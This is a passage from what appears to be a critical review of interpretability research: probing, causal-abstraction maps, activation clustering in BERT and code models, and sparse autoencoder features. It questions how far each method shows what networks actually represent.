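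### Larger networks and other rules

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) re-examined the claim with seven language models, including much larger ones such as LLaMA-2 and Mistral. After training on the full set of random games, each model produced an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%. Earlier training on ordinary text often made the models worse at Othello.

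Because probes can rely on incidental correlations, Yuan and Søgaard instead looked for a linear map that lines up one model's activations with another's. They report very similar activations across models and up to 99% accuracy in matching positions without paired examples. They consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes provided.

The comparison is evidence that different models learn similar things, but weaker evidence about what those things are. The activations come from the final layer, just before each model predicts a move. All seven models learn to predict nearly the same set of legal moves, so their final activations might align for that reason alone. The comparison also doesn't show whether the models label discs by owner or by colour. Repeating it with middle layers, and with pairs of boards that have the same legal moves but different discs,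 would help show whether the models share more than their legal-move predictions.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, give more direct evidence that the ownership labels apply beyond one game. They trained networks on games with different rules, including one in which trapped discs disappear instead of flipping. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked on all the networks. In networks trained on two games, the vectors from one game's probe changed the network's internal board state in the other game nearly as well as that game's own vectors.

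### Neurons that follow rules

If the network uses ownership to find legal moves, some of its neurons should respond to patterns of "mine" and "yours". In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for such neurons with decision trees, which predicted each neuron's activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions. The questions covered who owns a square, which move came last, and which discs it flipped. In a typical rule, a neuron becomes active when one square is empty, the next square along a diagonal is "yours", and the one after that is "mine", a pattern that makes the empty square a legal move.

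In the sixth layer, these trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves well when Singh and colleagues replaced the activity of such neurons with the trees' predictions, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

They also tested specific rules by removing, for each square, the neurons whose rule matched one pattern that makes a move there legal, such as a particular diagonal. The move's probability fell by an average of 0.057 on boards where that pattern made the move legal and 0.031 on boards where a different pattern did. It fell to less than 1% of its original value in 5.8% of cases in the first group and 1.5% in the second.

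The neurons therefore have some of the specific effect their rules predict, but other parts of the network usually keep the move available. The more than 1,100 neurons that the trees didn't fit well may follow longer rules, or respond to something people have no name for. The trees were also trained only on ownership labels. Training a second set on black and white labels, with the same number of questions, would show whether ownership describes these neurons better.

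### How powerful should a probe be?

A probe can be too weak or too powerful, and the Othello probes show both risks. The linear probe was too weak to find colour, although the network had the information needed to work it out. The nonlinear probe found colour, but it may have done the last step of the calculation itself. Selectivity, which measures how easily a probe memorises arbitrary labels, wouldn't show where that step took place, because the probe could learn a general rule for combining ownership with turn without memorising anything.

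Making a probe linear limits what it can compute, but whether a representation counts as linear depends on the choice of label. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron that measures the square of the distance between two objects, as in Newton's law of gravity. The neuron represents squared distance linearly but distance nonlinearly. Hewitt and Manning made a similar choice when they used squared distances for grammar.

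A successful linear probe also doesn't show that its category is a major part of the activation. According to *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), the category might account for only a small share of the variation among activations.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Interventions don't always remove the problem of powerful probes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that when an intervention relies on a very powerful map, a change to the activations can produce the expected output without showing that the network uses the information.

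They study a method for testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm. Suppose the task is to continue "Ann and Ben met. Ben gave the key to" with "Ann". The algorithm first sets a variable that records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and then picks the other person. The test has five steps:

1. Run the network on two sentences and record one layer's activation for each.
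2. Use a map to turn each activation into a new list of the same length, in a way that one can reverse exactly.
3. Copy the entries that supposedly hold the variable from the second list into the first.
4. Reverse the map and let the network finish processing the first sentence.
5. Check whether its answer matches the algorithm's answer after the same swap.

Training adjusts the map so that step 5 succeeds as often as possible. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect one exists for any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

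- One could number all the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as one can with texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because the map can act as a lookup table. Each activation identifies its input, so the map can compute the algorithm's output after a swap. It can then produce an activation that makes the network give that output, regardless of how the network itself solves the task.

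The first four conditions are fairly realistic. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost always holds in untrained language models if one ignores rounding. The fifth excludes networks that can't do the task from the theorem. In their experiments, however, nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on sentences like the one about Ann and Ben even when the language models had random weights and had learned nothing about names or giving.

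Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem describes an extreme form of overfitting. It doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. A map they trained on one set of names failed on another, although the learned maps did work on new sentences with familiar names. Testing on new names is therefore a good way to detect a lookup table.

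Another reply is to allow only linear maps, which can't match every network to every algorithm. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a linear map was close to perfect only after the model had learned the task, while the most powerful nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start of training. This suggests the linear map reflected what the model had learned. But Sutter and colleagues can't justify the restriction in general, and the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that no one had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents such a variable nonlinearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do.

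*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) later showed that linear maps can mislead too. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and the network ignores it. The second controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so the second entry is −1 for each, and their activations are (−3, −1) and (3, −1).

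A linear map can treat the sum of the two entries as a single variable. For "the man" the sum is −4, and for "the woman" it is 2. Giving "the man" the woman's value means adding 3 to each entry. The result is (0, 2), and the network now outputs "are". Gender seems to control the verb, although the network never uses it. The researchers found similar false variables in real language models when testing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

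The Othello interventions are less vulnerable to this objection because Nanda and colleagues fitted the vectors only to the labels on the board, and then measured how the vectors changed the network's moves. The interventions' success is therefore better evidence for the labels than that of a map trained to produce the right outputs, whose success may only reflect that training.

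## Word and code clusters compared with human labels

Researchers found the Othello network's categories by thinking about the game and trying new labels. That is hard to do for everything a language model might distinguish. Researchers can instead group the model's activations by similarity and then check which groups match human labels.

In one code model, 94% of the clusters matched a syntax label. But a model can pass the usual test for a match just by giving similar activations to copies of the same token. The evidence that BERT groups words by grammar is stronger.

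### Purity and coverage

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on many sentences or programs and record each token's activation at one layer.
2. Divide the activations into a fixed number of clusters, so that those in the same cluster are close together.
3. Use an automatic tool to give every token a human label, such as "plural noun".
4. Count a cluster as a match if at least 90% of its tokens share a label.

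If C is the set of tokens in a cluster and H is the set of tokens with a certain label, the cluster matches when

|C ∩ H| / |C| ≥ 0.9

A cluster of 20 tokens matches "plural noun" if 18 of them are plural nouns, no matter how many other plural nouns lie outside the cluster.

Coverage is the share of human labels that have at least one matching cluster. Suppose there are ten clusters and four labels, and nine clusters match "variable name" while the tenth matches nothing. Then 90% of clusters match a label, but coverage is only 25%. Coverage is also a lenient measure, because a label with 10,000 tokens counts as covered if one cluster of 20 tokens matches it.

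### A thousand clusters from BERT

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, clustered about 210,000 tokens from news articles. Their method starts with every token in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters. They stopped at 1,000 clusters. At BERT's last layer, the matches were:

| Kind of label | Matching clusters |
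|---|---|
| Part of speech | 297 |
| Letter case | 229 |
| Type of meaning, such as "place name" | 96 |
| How a word combines with its neighbours | 87 |
| Position in a phrase | 63 |
| WordNet category (from a dictionary of related words) | 39 |
| First word of a sentence | 35 |
| Shared sequence of letters | 20 |
| Psychological word category | 15 |
| Suffix | 5 |

Merging the parts of speech into nine coarse groups raised the share of clusters that matched from 30% to about 50%. The paper concludes that BERT has learned coarser categories than the standard ones. However, merging labels can never reduce the number of matches. A cluster of singular nouns still matches "noun", and a cluster that mixes singular and plural nouns now matches too. Merging the same labels into nine arbitrary groups would also produce some new matches, so the rise should be compared with the rise from arbitrary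 merging.

The differences between layers are stronger evidence. Part-of-speech matches were rare in the lower layers and most common in the middle and higher ones. If these matches came only from copies of the same word lying close together, they should also be common in the lower layers, where activations depend most on the word itself. BERT's later processing therefore seems to bring together words with the same grammatical role.

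Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) compared seven models in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*. Averaged over layers, the share of clusters that matched any kind of label ranged from 43.6% in XLNet to 72.4% in XLM-RoBERTa. The two multilingual models had the most matches, and Sajjad and colleagues suggest that learning many languages forces a model to learn more about grammar. Those two models had more part-of-speech matches than the others (24–26%, compared with 13–18%). But they also cut words into smaller pieces, and many of their clusters matched only because the words shared a few letters. A high match rate therefore doesn't mean that a model's categories are close to the ones people care about. It also doesn't predict performance, since XLNet had the lowest match rate but does better than BERT on a standard set of language tasks.

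### How easily can a cluster match?

Suppose a researcher ignores the activations and assigns tokens to clusters at random. The table shows the probability that a cluster matches a given label anyway:

| Share of all tokens with the label | Cluster of 2 | Cluster of 10 | Cluster of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 1% | almost 0 |
| 80% | 64% | 38% | 0.6% |
| 95% | 90% | 91% | 99% |

If 95% of tokens are variable names, about 346 of 350 random clusters of 100 tokens will match a human label. Coverage reveals this problem because all the matches are with the same label.

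Small clusters match easily even when no label is so common. Sajjad and colleagues acknowledge that too many clusters would give "high but wrong" scores. For example, a cluster containing only "good" and "great" would match the label "adjective". If every item has its own cluster, every cluster is perfectly pure, as Stanford NLP explains in an online textbook. Sajjad's team tried between 200 and 1,600 clusters and chose 1,000 as a compromise. Using 600 gave similar trends across layers, but the overall percentage of matches could still depend on the number of clusters.

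Random matches probably explain little of BERT's part-of-speech result, because the model's clusters average about 210 tokens and no part of speech makes up close to 90% of English words.

Repeated words are harder to rule out. Suppose some code contains 350 distinct tokens, each with a single syntax label, and a network gives each token a random activation that is the same wherever the token appears. With 350 clusters, each token can have its own. Every cluster then matches a syntax label and coverage is 100%, even though the network hasn't grouped `for` with `while` or `public` with `private`. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) reduces this problem by counting only clusters with more than five different words.

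De Vries, Geva and Trotman (2012) proposed judging clusters of documents by how far their scores diverge from a random baseline. The equivalent for tokens would be to shuffle them among the clusters, keeping each cluster's size the same, and count the matches again. A second baseline should use the random activations from the example above, because shuffling breaks up clusters of one repeated word and so can't show how many matches those clusters produce.

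*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared clusters from more than 40 language models with 34 categories from psychology experiments, such as "furniture" and "bird". It used a score corrected for chance, which averages 0 for random clusters and is 1 for a perfect match. Every model did better than chance, with an average of about 0.55 at the best layer. Word2Vec and GloVe, two much older methods that give each word one fixed vector, scored about as well. Agreement with these categories can therefore come from simple statistics about which words appear together. But the comparison may understate what newer models add, because the experiments used isolated words, which gave the models little context to use.

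### 328 of 350 clusters in CodeBERT

In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (October 2025), Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues applied the method to solutions to programming problems. They used k-means clustering, which assigns each activation to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats until the clusters barely change. The labels came from a parser that gives each token its type in the syntax tree.

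At CodeBERT's last layer, 328 of 350 clusters matched a label, but they covered only 36 of the 72 labels, an average of about nine clusters per covered label.

Spelling may explain many of the extra clusters. In about a third of clusters, at least 80% of the tokens shared a prefix, and in nearly a third, at least 80% shared a suffix. One cluster contained names such as `tab1`, `sum1` and `ans1`. If the parser labels them all as identifiers (names chosen by the programmer), the cluster counts as a syntactic match, even though the final "1" is what distinguishes these names from other identifiers.

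Other clusters are better evidence of abstraction. One groups `def` from Python with `function` from JavaScript, which are spelled differently but have the same role. The token `<` appears in one cluster with other comparison operators and in another with PHP's opening tag. A table of tokens and their usual labels couldn't produce that split. Counting how often different words with the same role end up together, and how often the same word is split by role, would be more informative than counting pure clusters.

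Before clustering, the researchers removed tokens that appeared more than 15,000 times, such as `int`, `{` and `;`, because these would have formed large, uninformative clusters. Dalvi and colleagues also removed function words such as "the" and any word that appeared more than ten times. Removing frequent tokens leaves fewer clusters filled by one repeated word, but it also increases the share of remaining tokens that have common labels such as "identifier", which makes chance matches more likely. If the 72 labels include separate ones for `{` and `;`, it also makes full coverage impossible, because no remaining cluster could match those labels.

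The other two code models had fewer matches. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite had 274 matching clusters covering 20 labels, and UniXcoder had only 96, covering 5. UniXcoder's training included tasks meant to capture the structure of code, so its low count is surprising. As in Anand and colleagues' tests, though, clustering may have missed syntax that a trained projection like AST-Probe's could find.

Sharma and colleagues also clustered versions of CodeBERT that they had trained further on three tasks:

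| Further training | Matching clusters | Labels covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 328 | 36 | 50.0% |
| Labelling syntax-tree nodes | 341 | 55 | 76.4% |
| Detecting code that won't compile | 306 | 25 | 34.7% |
| Identifying the programming language | 295 | 21 | 12.7% |

The fall to 12.7% is exaggerated because that test used labels from six programming languages. If 21 labels are 12.7% of the total, there must have been about 165 labels, not 72. The test also used different code. Clustering the original CodeBERT on the same six-language code would show how much of the change came from the training.

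### Clusters that match nothing

An unmatched cluster might be a category that the network uses but people have no label for, or it might be a product of the clustering method. Dalvi and colleagues found some unmatched clusters that combined existing labels, such as singular and plural nouns for food and plants. Others had an obvious theme that wasn't on their list of labels, such as compound words, and some made no sense to them.

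They also asked three people to examine 279 clusters from the last layer, whether or not the clusters matched a label. After settling disagreements, they counted 243 as meaningful. Of two neighbouring clusters of decimal numbers, one held percentages and the other held amounts of money. Another cluster grouped "Granny" and "Aunt" with "housekeeper" and "Maid", even where the sentence gave no sign of the housekeeper's gender. A probe for nouns would not have revealed this association, which could matter if the model were used to screen job applicants.

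The 87% figure needs a control, because people are good at finding themes in lists of words. For comparison, the annotators could also have judged clusters from an untrained network or from fixed word vectors, without knowing the source of each cluster. The reported agreement between annotators is also probably too high, because it was measured by comparing each person's answers with final decisions that those answers helped determine.

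In CodeBERT, 22 clusters matched no syntax label. Sharma and colleagues describe clusters that mix control flow, error handling and variable names, and suggest that these reflect higher-level abstractions. They could also be groups of leftover tokens, because k-means assigns every token to a cluster. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) used a method that can leave tokens out, on models including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. The median share of tokens it placed in clusters was only 45%, falling from about 65% in early layers to 40% in later ones. This is partly because a cluster needed at least 50 of the 100,000 sampled tokens, which excludes rare categories. Still, k-means may draw many boundaries through regions with no natural break. Researchers could cluster a second sample of code and check whether the same unmatched groups appear again.

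### Rewriting the code

Sharma and colleagues tested whether the clusters persist after edits to the code that shouldn't change what it does. They made the edits, clustered the activations again, and paired each old cluster with a new one so that the total overlap was as large as possible. The overlap of a pair is the number of tokens in both clusters divided by the number in at least one. For {`i`, `j`, `k`, `n`} and {`i`, `j`, `k`, `m`}, it is 3/5. The sensitivity index is 1 minus the average overlap, so lower values mean more stable clusters.

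They report an average index of 0.288 and conclude that the clusters are robust. But three of the 14 results in that average compare further-trained versions of the model, not edited code. Two of these three are exactly 0, which means the compared versions had identical clusters. That is hard to believe, because the same kinds of training changed how many clusters matched a label. Perhaps the software compared those clusters with themselves.

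For the 11 edits alone, the average is 0.31. One of the 11 values is also exactly 0, possibly because the edit changed nothing in these programs. Without it, the average is 0.34. At 0.34, two clusters of 100 tokens would share about 80.

Even this figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. K-means usually starts from random centres, so running it twice on the same code can also give different clusters. If two such runs had an index of 0.3, the edits would have made almost no difference. The largest change, 0.47, came from putting statements in a random order. Unless the researchers swapped only independent statements, this would alter what many programs do, and the clusters should then change if the network tracks program behaviour.

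### Labels from a language model

A parser can identify an operator but has no label for "error reporting", so Sharma and colleagues had computer science students label 500 clusters. They then used language models to label clusters from their tokens and example lines of code. An expert judged GPT-4o's descriptions of meaning better than the students' in 83.2% of cases.

This shows that GPT-4o is good at describing groups of tokens, but not that its descriptions capture why the network grouped them, because GPT-4o isn't given the activations. In an early version without example code, GPT-4o labeled `<` an "Opening Bracket" where the symbol marked a type constraint. Adding the code improved the label, although the cluster was the same. The prompt also included a question about what the tokens achieve in the program, which makes a functional description more likely even if the network grouped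 them by spelling.

A good label should predict which other tokens belong to the cluster. Researchers could hide some of a cluster's tokens, mix them with tokens from similar clusters, and ask another language model to pick them out using only the label. They should also have GPT-4o label random groups of tokens to see how often it produces a convincing theme. Specht and colleagues would need similar checks for their finding that 53% of clusters in Qwen3-8B are syntactic, compared with 45% in Llama 3.1, because a language model made that classification too.

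### Training a model on human categories

A network's groupings depend heavily on the task it is trained for. When Durrani and colleagues further trained BERT to label parts of speech, the share of clusters matching those labels rose from at most 23% to about 84%. When they trained it to recognise positive and negative reviews, the share in the final layers fell below 5%. BERT can evidently learn the human categories, but the 84% match is little help in judging whether it had them before this training.

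The same problem affects probes. In *ConceptCoder*, Rahman, Tong and Le (March 2026) trained nine language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to find security flaws and to recognise seven human categories of code statement. For example, `free(p)` belongs to "memory free" and `if (p == NULL)` to "null check". Linear probes then detected these categories with F1 scores about 10 to 40 points higher than in models trained only to find flaws.

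This improvement is to be expected, because the training attached a classifier for the seven categories to each model and adjusted the activations until that classifier worked. A linear probe does much the same job as the classifier. The probe's success on new code shows that the training worked beyond the examples used. To find out whether the models already had the categories, researchers would have to probe them before this training. They could also train a model on six categories and probe for the seventh.

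The study provides more evidence about whether the categories are useful. In the version used to find flaws, each model is designed to use its category predictions in its final decision. Detection improved in all nine models. Rahman and colleagues also tried categories that have little to do with the flaws, such as loop headers and constant assignments. Averaged over the nine models, the F1 score was 66.1 with ordinary training, 70.8 with the irrelevant categories and 72.5 with the relevant ones, so about three quarters of the gain didn't require relevant categories. Training on randomly assigned categories would show whether even the irrelevant ones helped because of their meaning.

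The detectors also remained easy to mislead. The researchers renamed variables and inserted function calls that had no effect, using names and calls that had appeared only in the opposite class during training. F1 fell to between 13 and 39, which was higher than without the categories in every model but far below the scores on ordinary code. `free(p)` releases memory whatever the variable is called, so renaming shouldn't affect a detector that relied only on correctly recognised categories. But the inserted calls may have caused some of the drop by adding misleading categories. Running the concept probes on code with only the variables renamed would show whether the models had learned to recognise "memory free" or partly relied on the names that usually appear with it.

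## Correct and incorrect code, and features found without labels

Clustering puts each activation into a single group, although one token can be a variable name, part of a loop condition and the last item on its line at once. A sparse autoencoder instead describes each activation as a mixture of a few patterns, called features. Nobody labels these features in advance, so researchers often present them as the network's own units. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, searched such features for signs that a language model can distinguish correct from incorrect code.

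The feature they report as a reliable predictor of incorrect code does slightly worse than calling every program incorrect. The feature they use to steer the model towards correct code seems to control whether it writes code at all. Training without labels still involves human categories, because someone has to choose the features and name them.

### From an activation to a few features

The encoder turns an activation x into a longer list f, with one number for each feature:

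f = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

The function σ turns small and negative values into zero, so most features are inactive on any given input. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation:

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Apart from the constant b_dec, the rebuilt activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its number in f. Training minimises

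‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises long descriptions. A larger λ gives fewer active features and more errors.

Suppose an activation has two entries, and the directions for "blue" and "square" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The activation (3, 4) is then 3 times "blue" plus 4 times "square", and using these two features incurs a penalty of 2λ. If the autoencoder also has a "blue square" feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8), 5 times that feature gives the same activation with a penalty of only λ. Training therefore favours the combined feature, even if the network itself handles colour and shape separately.

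The argument that features found without labels are the network's own units starts from the fact that a network tracks more properties than its activations have entries, so a single entry may respond to both Python syntax and Korean text. If only a few properties matter for any one input, describing each activation with only a few features should separate the properties.

### Choosing features for "correct" and "incorrect"

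Tahimic and Cheng studied Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on a benchmark of about 1,000 basic Python problems. Each prompt contained the problem's description, three test cases and the comment `# Solution:`. A solution counted as correct if it passed all three tests. The researchers recorded the activation at the prompt's last token, before the model had written any code. They used half the problems to choose features from the model's 26 layers.

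They chose features for prediction by comparing how strongly each one was active before correct and incorrect solutions, and features for steering by comparing how often each one was active. On the second measure, a feature active before 60% of correct solutions and 38% of incorrect ones would score 0.22, about the same as the best "correct" feature they found.

The autoencoder learned its features without labels, but this selection used the labels "correct" and "incorrect", so the result is in effect a probe that can use only one feature. The best of several hundred thousand candidates will also look good partly by luck. The formula for the prediction score makes this worse because it averages only the cases in which a feature is active but uses the square root of the total number of cases, which doubles the score of a feature that is active a quarter of the time. The results on problems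 not used in the selection are therefore much more informative.

### An alarm for 98% of programs

The reported percentages fit a test set of 388 problems, of which the model solved 116 and failed 272. These are the results converted to counts, with a baseline that flags every program:

| Feature | Programs flagged | Flagged rightly | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if all are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
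| "Incorrect" | 381 | 268 | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| "Correct" | 265 | 96 | 0.362 | 0.828 | 0.504 | 0.460 |

The "incorrect" feature left only 7 programs unflagged, and 4 of those were wrong. Tahimic and Cheng suggest using it as an alarm for code that needs review, but a developer would have to review nearly every program.

They also conclude that the model represents incorrect code as an anomaly and has no matching representation of correct code. But the gap between the two features' F1 scores comes mostly from the model's 70% failure rate. Both features have an AUROC of about 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5, so they separate correct from incorrect code about equally badly.

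The failure rate may also explain why error detection seemed to improve when the model chose its words more randomly. F1 rose to 0.986, which is what flagging every program as incorrect would score if 97% of programs failed. In a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions, which solved more problems, F1 fell to 0.772, while flagging every program would have scored 0.762.

"Incorrect code" would be a poor name for this feature even if it were more accurate, because the researchers measured it before the model wrote any code. With random sampling, a model can write one correct and one incorrect solution to the same prompt, and the feature would have the same value for both. At best, the feature predicts how difficult the problem is for this model. A test for correctness would measure the feature at the end of finished programs, in pairs that differ only in a detail such as `<` instead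 of `<=`.

### Steering and removal

Tahimic and Cheng steered the model by adding 29 times the "correct" steering feature's direction to its activations. This fixed 11 of the 272 failed programs but broke 17 of the 116 correct ones, so the number of correct programs fell from 116 to 110. They propose steering only when the alarm predicts an error. But the alarm flagged all but 3 of the correct programs, so this would have prevented at most 3 of the 17 breakages. An alarm set to flag fewer programs could prevent more, but with an AUROC of 0.6 it would also miss many programs that need fixing.

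Steering also raised the model's attention to the test cases by 14.6 percentage points. Tahimic and Cheng infer that successful coding depends on the tests more than on the problem description, and advise programmers to write prompts accordingly. Since the same steering broke more programs than it fixed, the extra attention isn't clearly helpful. Removing the tests from some prompts and the descriptions from others would check their inference directly.

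The removal experiment had a much larger effect. The researchers changed the model's weights so that no layer could write anything in the "correct" direction. This broke 97 of the 116 correct programs, compared with 22 when they removed a control feature. The control came from layer 1 and the "correct" feature from layer 16, so several random directions from layer 16 would have been a better comparison. Still, the difference is good evidence that the model uses this direction for something.

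The name "start writing code" fits the results better than "correct". With the direction removed, the model wrote comments or nothing where it had previously written working code, and the comments were still relevant to the problem. The feature also mainly raises the probability of spaces, tabs and comment marks. One could compare the two names by looking only at outputs that contain runnable code. If the share of correct programs among them stays the same after the removal, the direction has little to do with correctness.

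The feature chosen for steering towards "incorrect" is even more clearly misnamed. Steering the model along this feature's direction made it repeat the digit 8, and the words the feature promotes most are mostly variants of "eight". Tahimic and Cheng acknowledge that their selection method failed here.

### How many units does a network have?

Even a correctly named feature may appear only because of the autoencoder's size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 features, trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. In the autoencoder with 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in the one with 768. One of these 657 responds to the phrase "make sure". When this phrase appeared, the smaller autoencoder's errors rose about twice as much as the larger one's, which suggests that the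 smaller one did not capture the information at all.

Larger autoencoders also combine concepts into single features. To separate them, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of an autoencoder with 49,152 features. It split an "Einstein" feature into parts that included "scientists", "famous people", "German" and "words starting with a capital E". Given only the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the parts reproduced only 55% of the variation in the directions, so they may leave out some of what the "Einstein" feature contains.

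They conclude that no single autoencoder size gives a complete list of indivisible units, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task. Finding or not finding a feature for a human category is therefore weak evidence by itself. For the same network, one autoencoder might have a feature for loops, while a larger one has separate features for loops over lists and loops over ranges.

### Where the names come from

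Researchers usually name a feature by showing a language model the texts that activate it most and asking what those texts have in common. They then score the name by how well another model can use it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that these scores fail to separate trained networks from ones with random weights, so a high score doesn't by itself show that the name describes something the network has learned.

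Features in a random network can have accurate names because random layers still pass on some information about the words they receive, as the random-network control for probes showed. For example, a feature might be active only on "freezer". The name "the word freezer" would then accurately describe the text that activates the feature, but it would not be evidence that training gave the network a concept.

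A feature's name can also describe texts that the feature doesn't respond to. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model texts that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and checked whether the feature was active on them too. Of 1,347 features with high scores for their names, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. People rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it, so bad imitations explain few of the failures.

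The 82 features are only 6% of the total, and most features scored well. A few of the 82 may also have scored low by chance, since each was tested on only ten texts. A feature that is active on 70% of suitable texts would score 50% or less about 15% of the time. However, Tian and colleagues had excluded about four fifths of the features they sampled, mostly because those features were rarely active or not active on shortened texts, and nobody knows how often the excluded features miss cases. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger autoencoders. One known cause is that a "maths" feature may stay inactive when a more specific "algebra" feature is active. Missed cases could be dangerous if a monitor relies on a "harmful requests" feature.

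Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue that texts can't show what a feature does in the network, however well they match its name. They calculate from the model's weights which words a feature promotes. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models promote a coherent group of words, such as "cold", "frozen" and "refrigerated". That share depends on cut-offs they chose, but the groups do predict effects. They compared features that have a coherent group with similar features that don't. In 88–100% of pairs across the layers they tested, removing the feature with the coherent group changed the score of its top word more than removing the other feature did. Checking promoted words also exposed the "eight" feature.

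The other three quarters may still have a function, such as directing attention to certain tokens. Researchers who keep only the features they can name convincingly tend to miss these, and any other part of the network's organisation that doesn't match a human concept.

### Finding concepts that nobody listed

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to testing for known ones. They cite Kantamneni and colleagues, who trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players. Classifiers that used autoencoder features did no better than those that used the original activations, which already contain all the information in the features. In another evaluation, simple prompting worked better than autoencoders for steering.

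A feature that misses some cases does less harm when researchers use it only for discovery. To find out what makes people click on headlines, for example, a researcher can train an autoencoder on many headlines, pick the features that predict clicks, and name them. The researcher can then label headlines directly for a named concept, such as "surprise", and test whether it predicts clicks. This test doesn't depend on the feature, but it does need new headlines. If a researcher tries 10,000 unrelated features at the usual 5% significance level, about 500 will seem to predict clicks by chance.

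The same approach can produce hypotheses about a model. In one study that Peng and colleagues describe, a model writing a rhyming couplet had a "rabbit" feature active before it began the second line, which it then ended with "rabbit". The researchers confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme by intervening on it. Labelling texts directly wouldn't have been enough, because the hypothesis is about the network.

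Peng and colleagues accept that people who mainly want to steer models or monitor them for known dangers may not see this as a reason to use autoencoders. They also mention newer studies with good results on known concepts, so the division isn't strict. The code-correctness study concerns a known concept, and comparing its autoencoder with an ordinary linear probe on the same activations would show whether the autoencoder helped.

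They use "unknown" to mean only that the researcher can't say beforehand which concept will answer the question. The concept may be a familiar one, such as surprise or rabbits. With this method, people don't have to guess the right category, but the result is still a concept with an ordinary English name.

### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that this last step is a mistake. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where their concepts look alike. Calling part of a network a "sentiment neuron" encourages people to think it matches their own idea of sentiment. A new word, such as "sentiment-M", would remind them that it may not. People could also combine the new word with others in a sentence, which is hard to do with a list of activations.

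They tested this by adding a new word to the vocabulary of a Gemma model. Training changed only the list of numbers that represents the word. In the length example, the new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. The training data paired answers of the right length with answers of the wrong length. On new requests, Gemma never stayed within the limits when the prompt used "ensure", but stayed within them much more often when it used the new word.

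The example shows that a trained word can control a model. But length is a human concept that already has a name, so the example doesn't show that people need new words to understand machines. It also leaves open what meaning the model has learned for the word. If the new "ensure" also made answers longer when requests didn't mention length, its meaning would be closer to "write a lot".

In another experiment, which went from machine to human, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word on answers that Gemma had rated as good or bad. When they used this word to ask for "extremely good" answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones, so the word captures something about Gemma's ratings. A further step would be to show people examples and test whether they can predict which new answers Gemma will rate higher.

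One objection is that people can describe any new concept with existing words. Hewitt and colleagues agree that this may be possible, but reply that long descriptions are impractical. Without the word "house", for example, nobody could easily form "houseboat". This is a good reason to use new words for convenience and to warn against false familiarity, but it doesn't support a claim as strong as the paper's title.

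They also expect the concepts of superhuman systems to move further from human ones, and reject the idea that machine concepts will become more human as models improve. Some evidence from chess supports this. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts such as control of the centre could be decoded with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50–65% from deeper ones. However, the deeper layers may contain the same information in a different form, as with black and white discs in Othello.

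### Teaching grandmasters without a name

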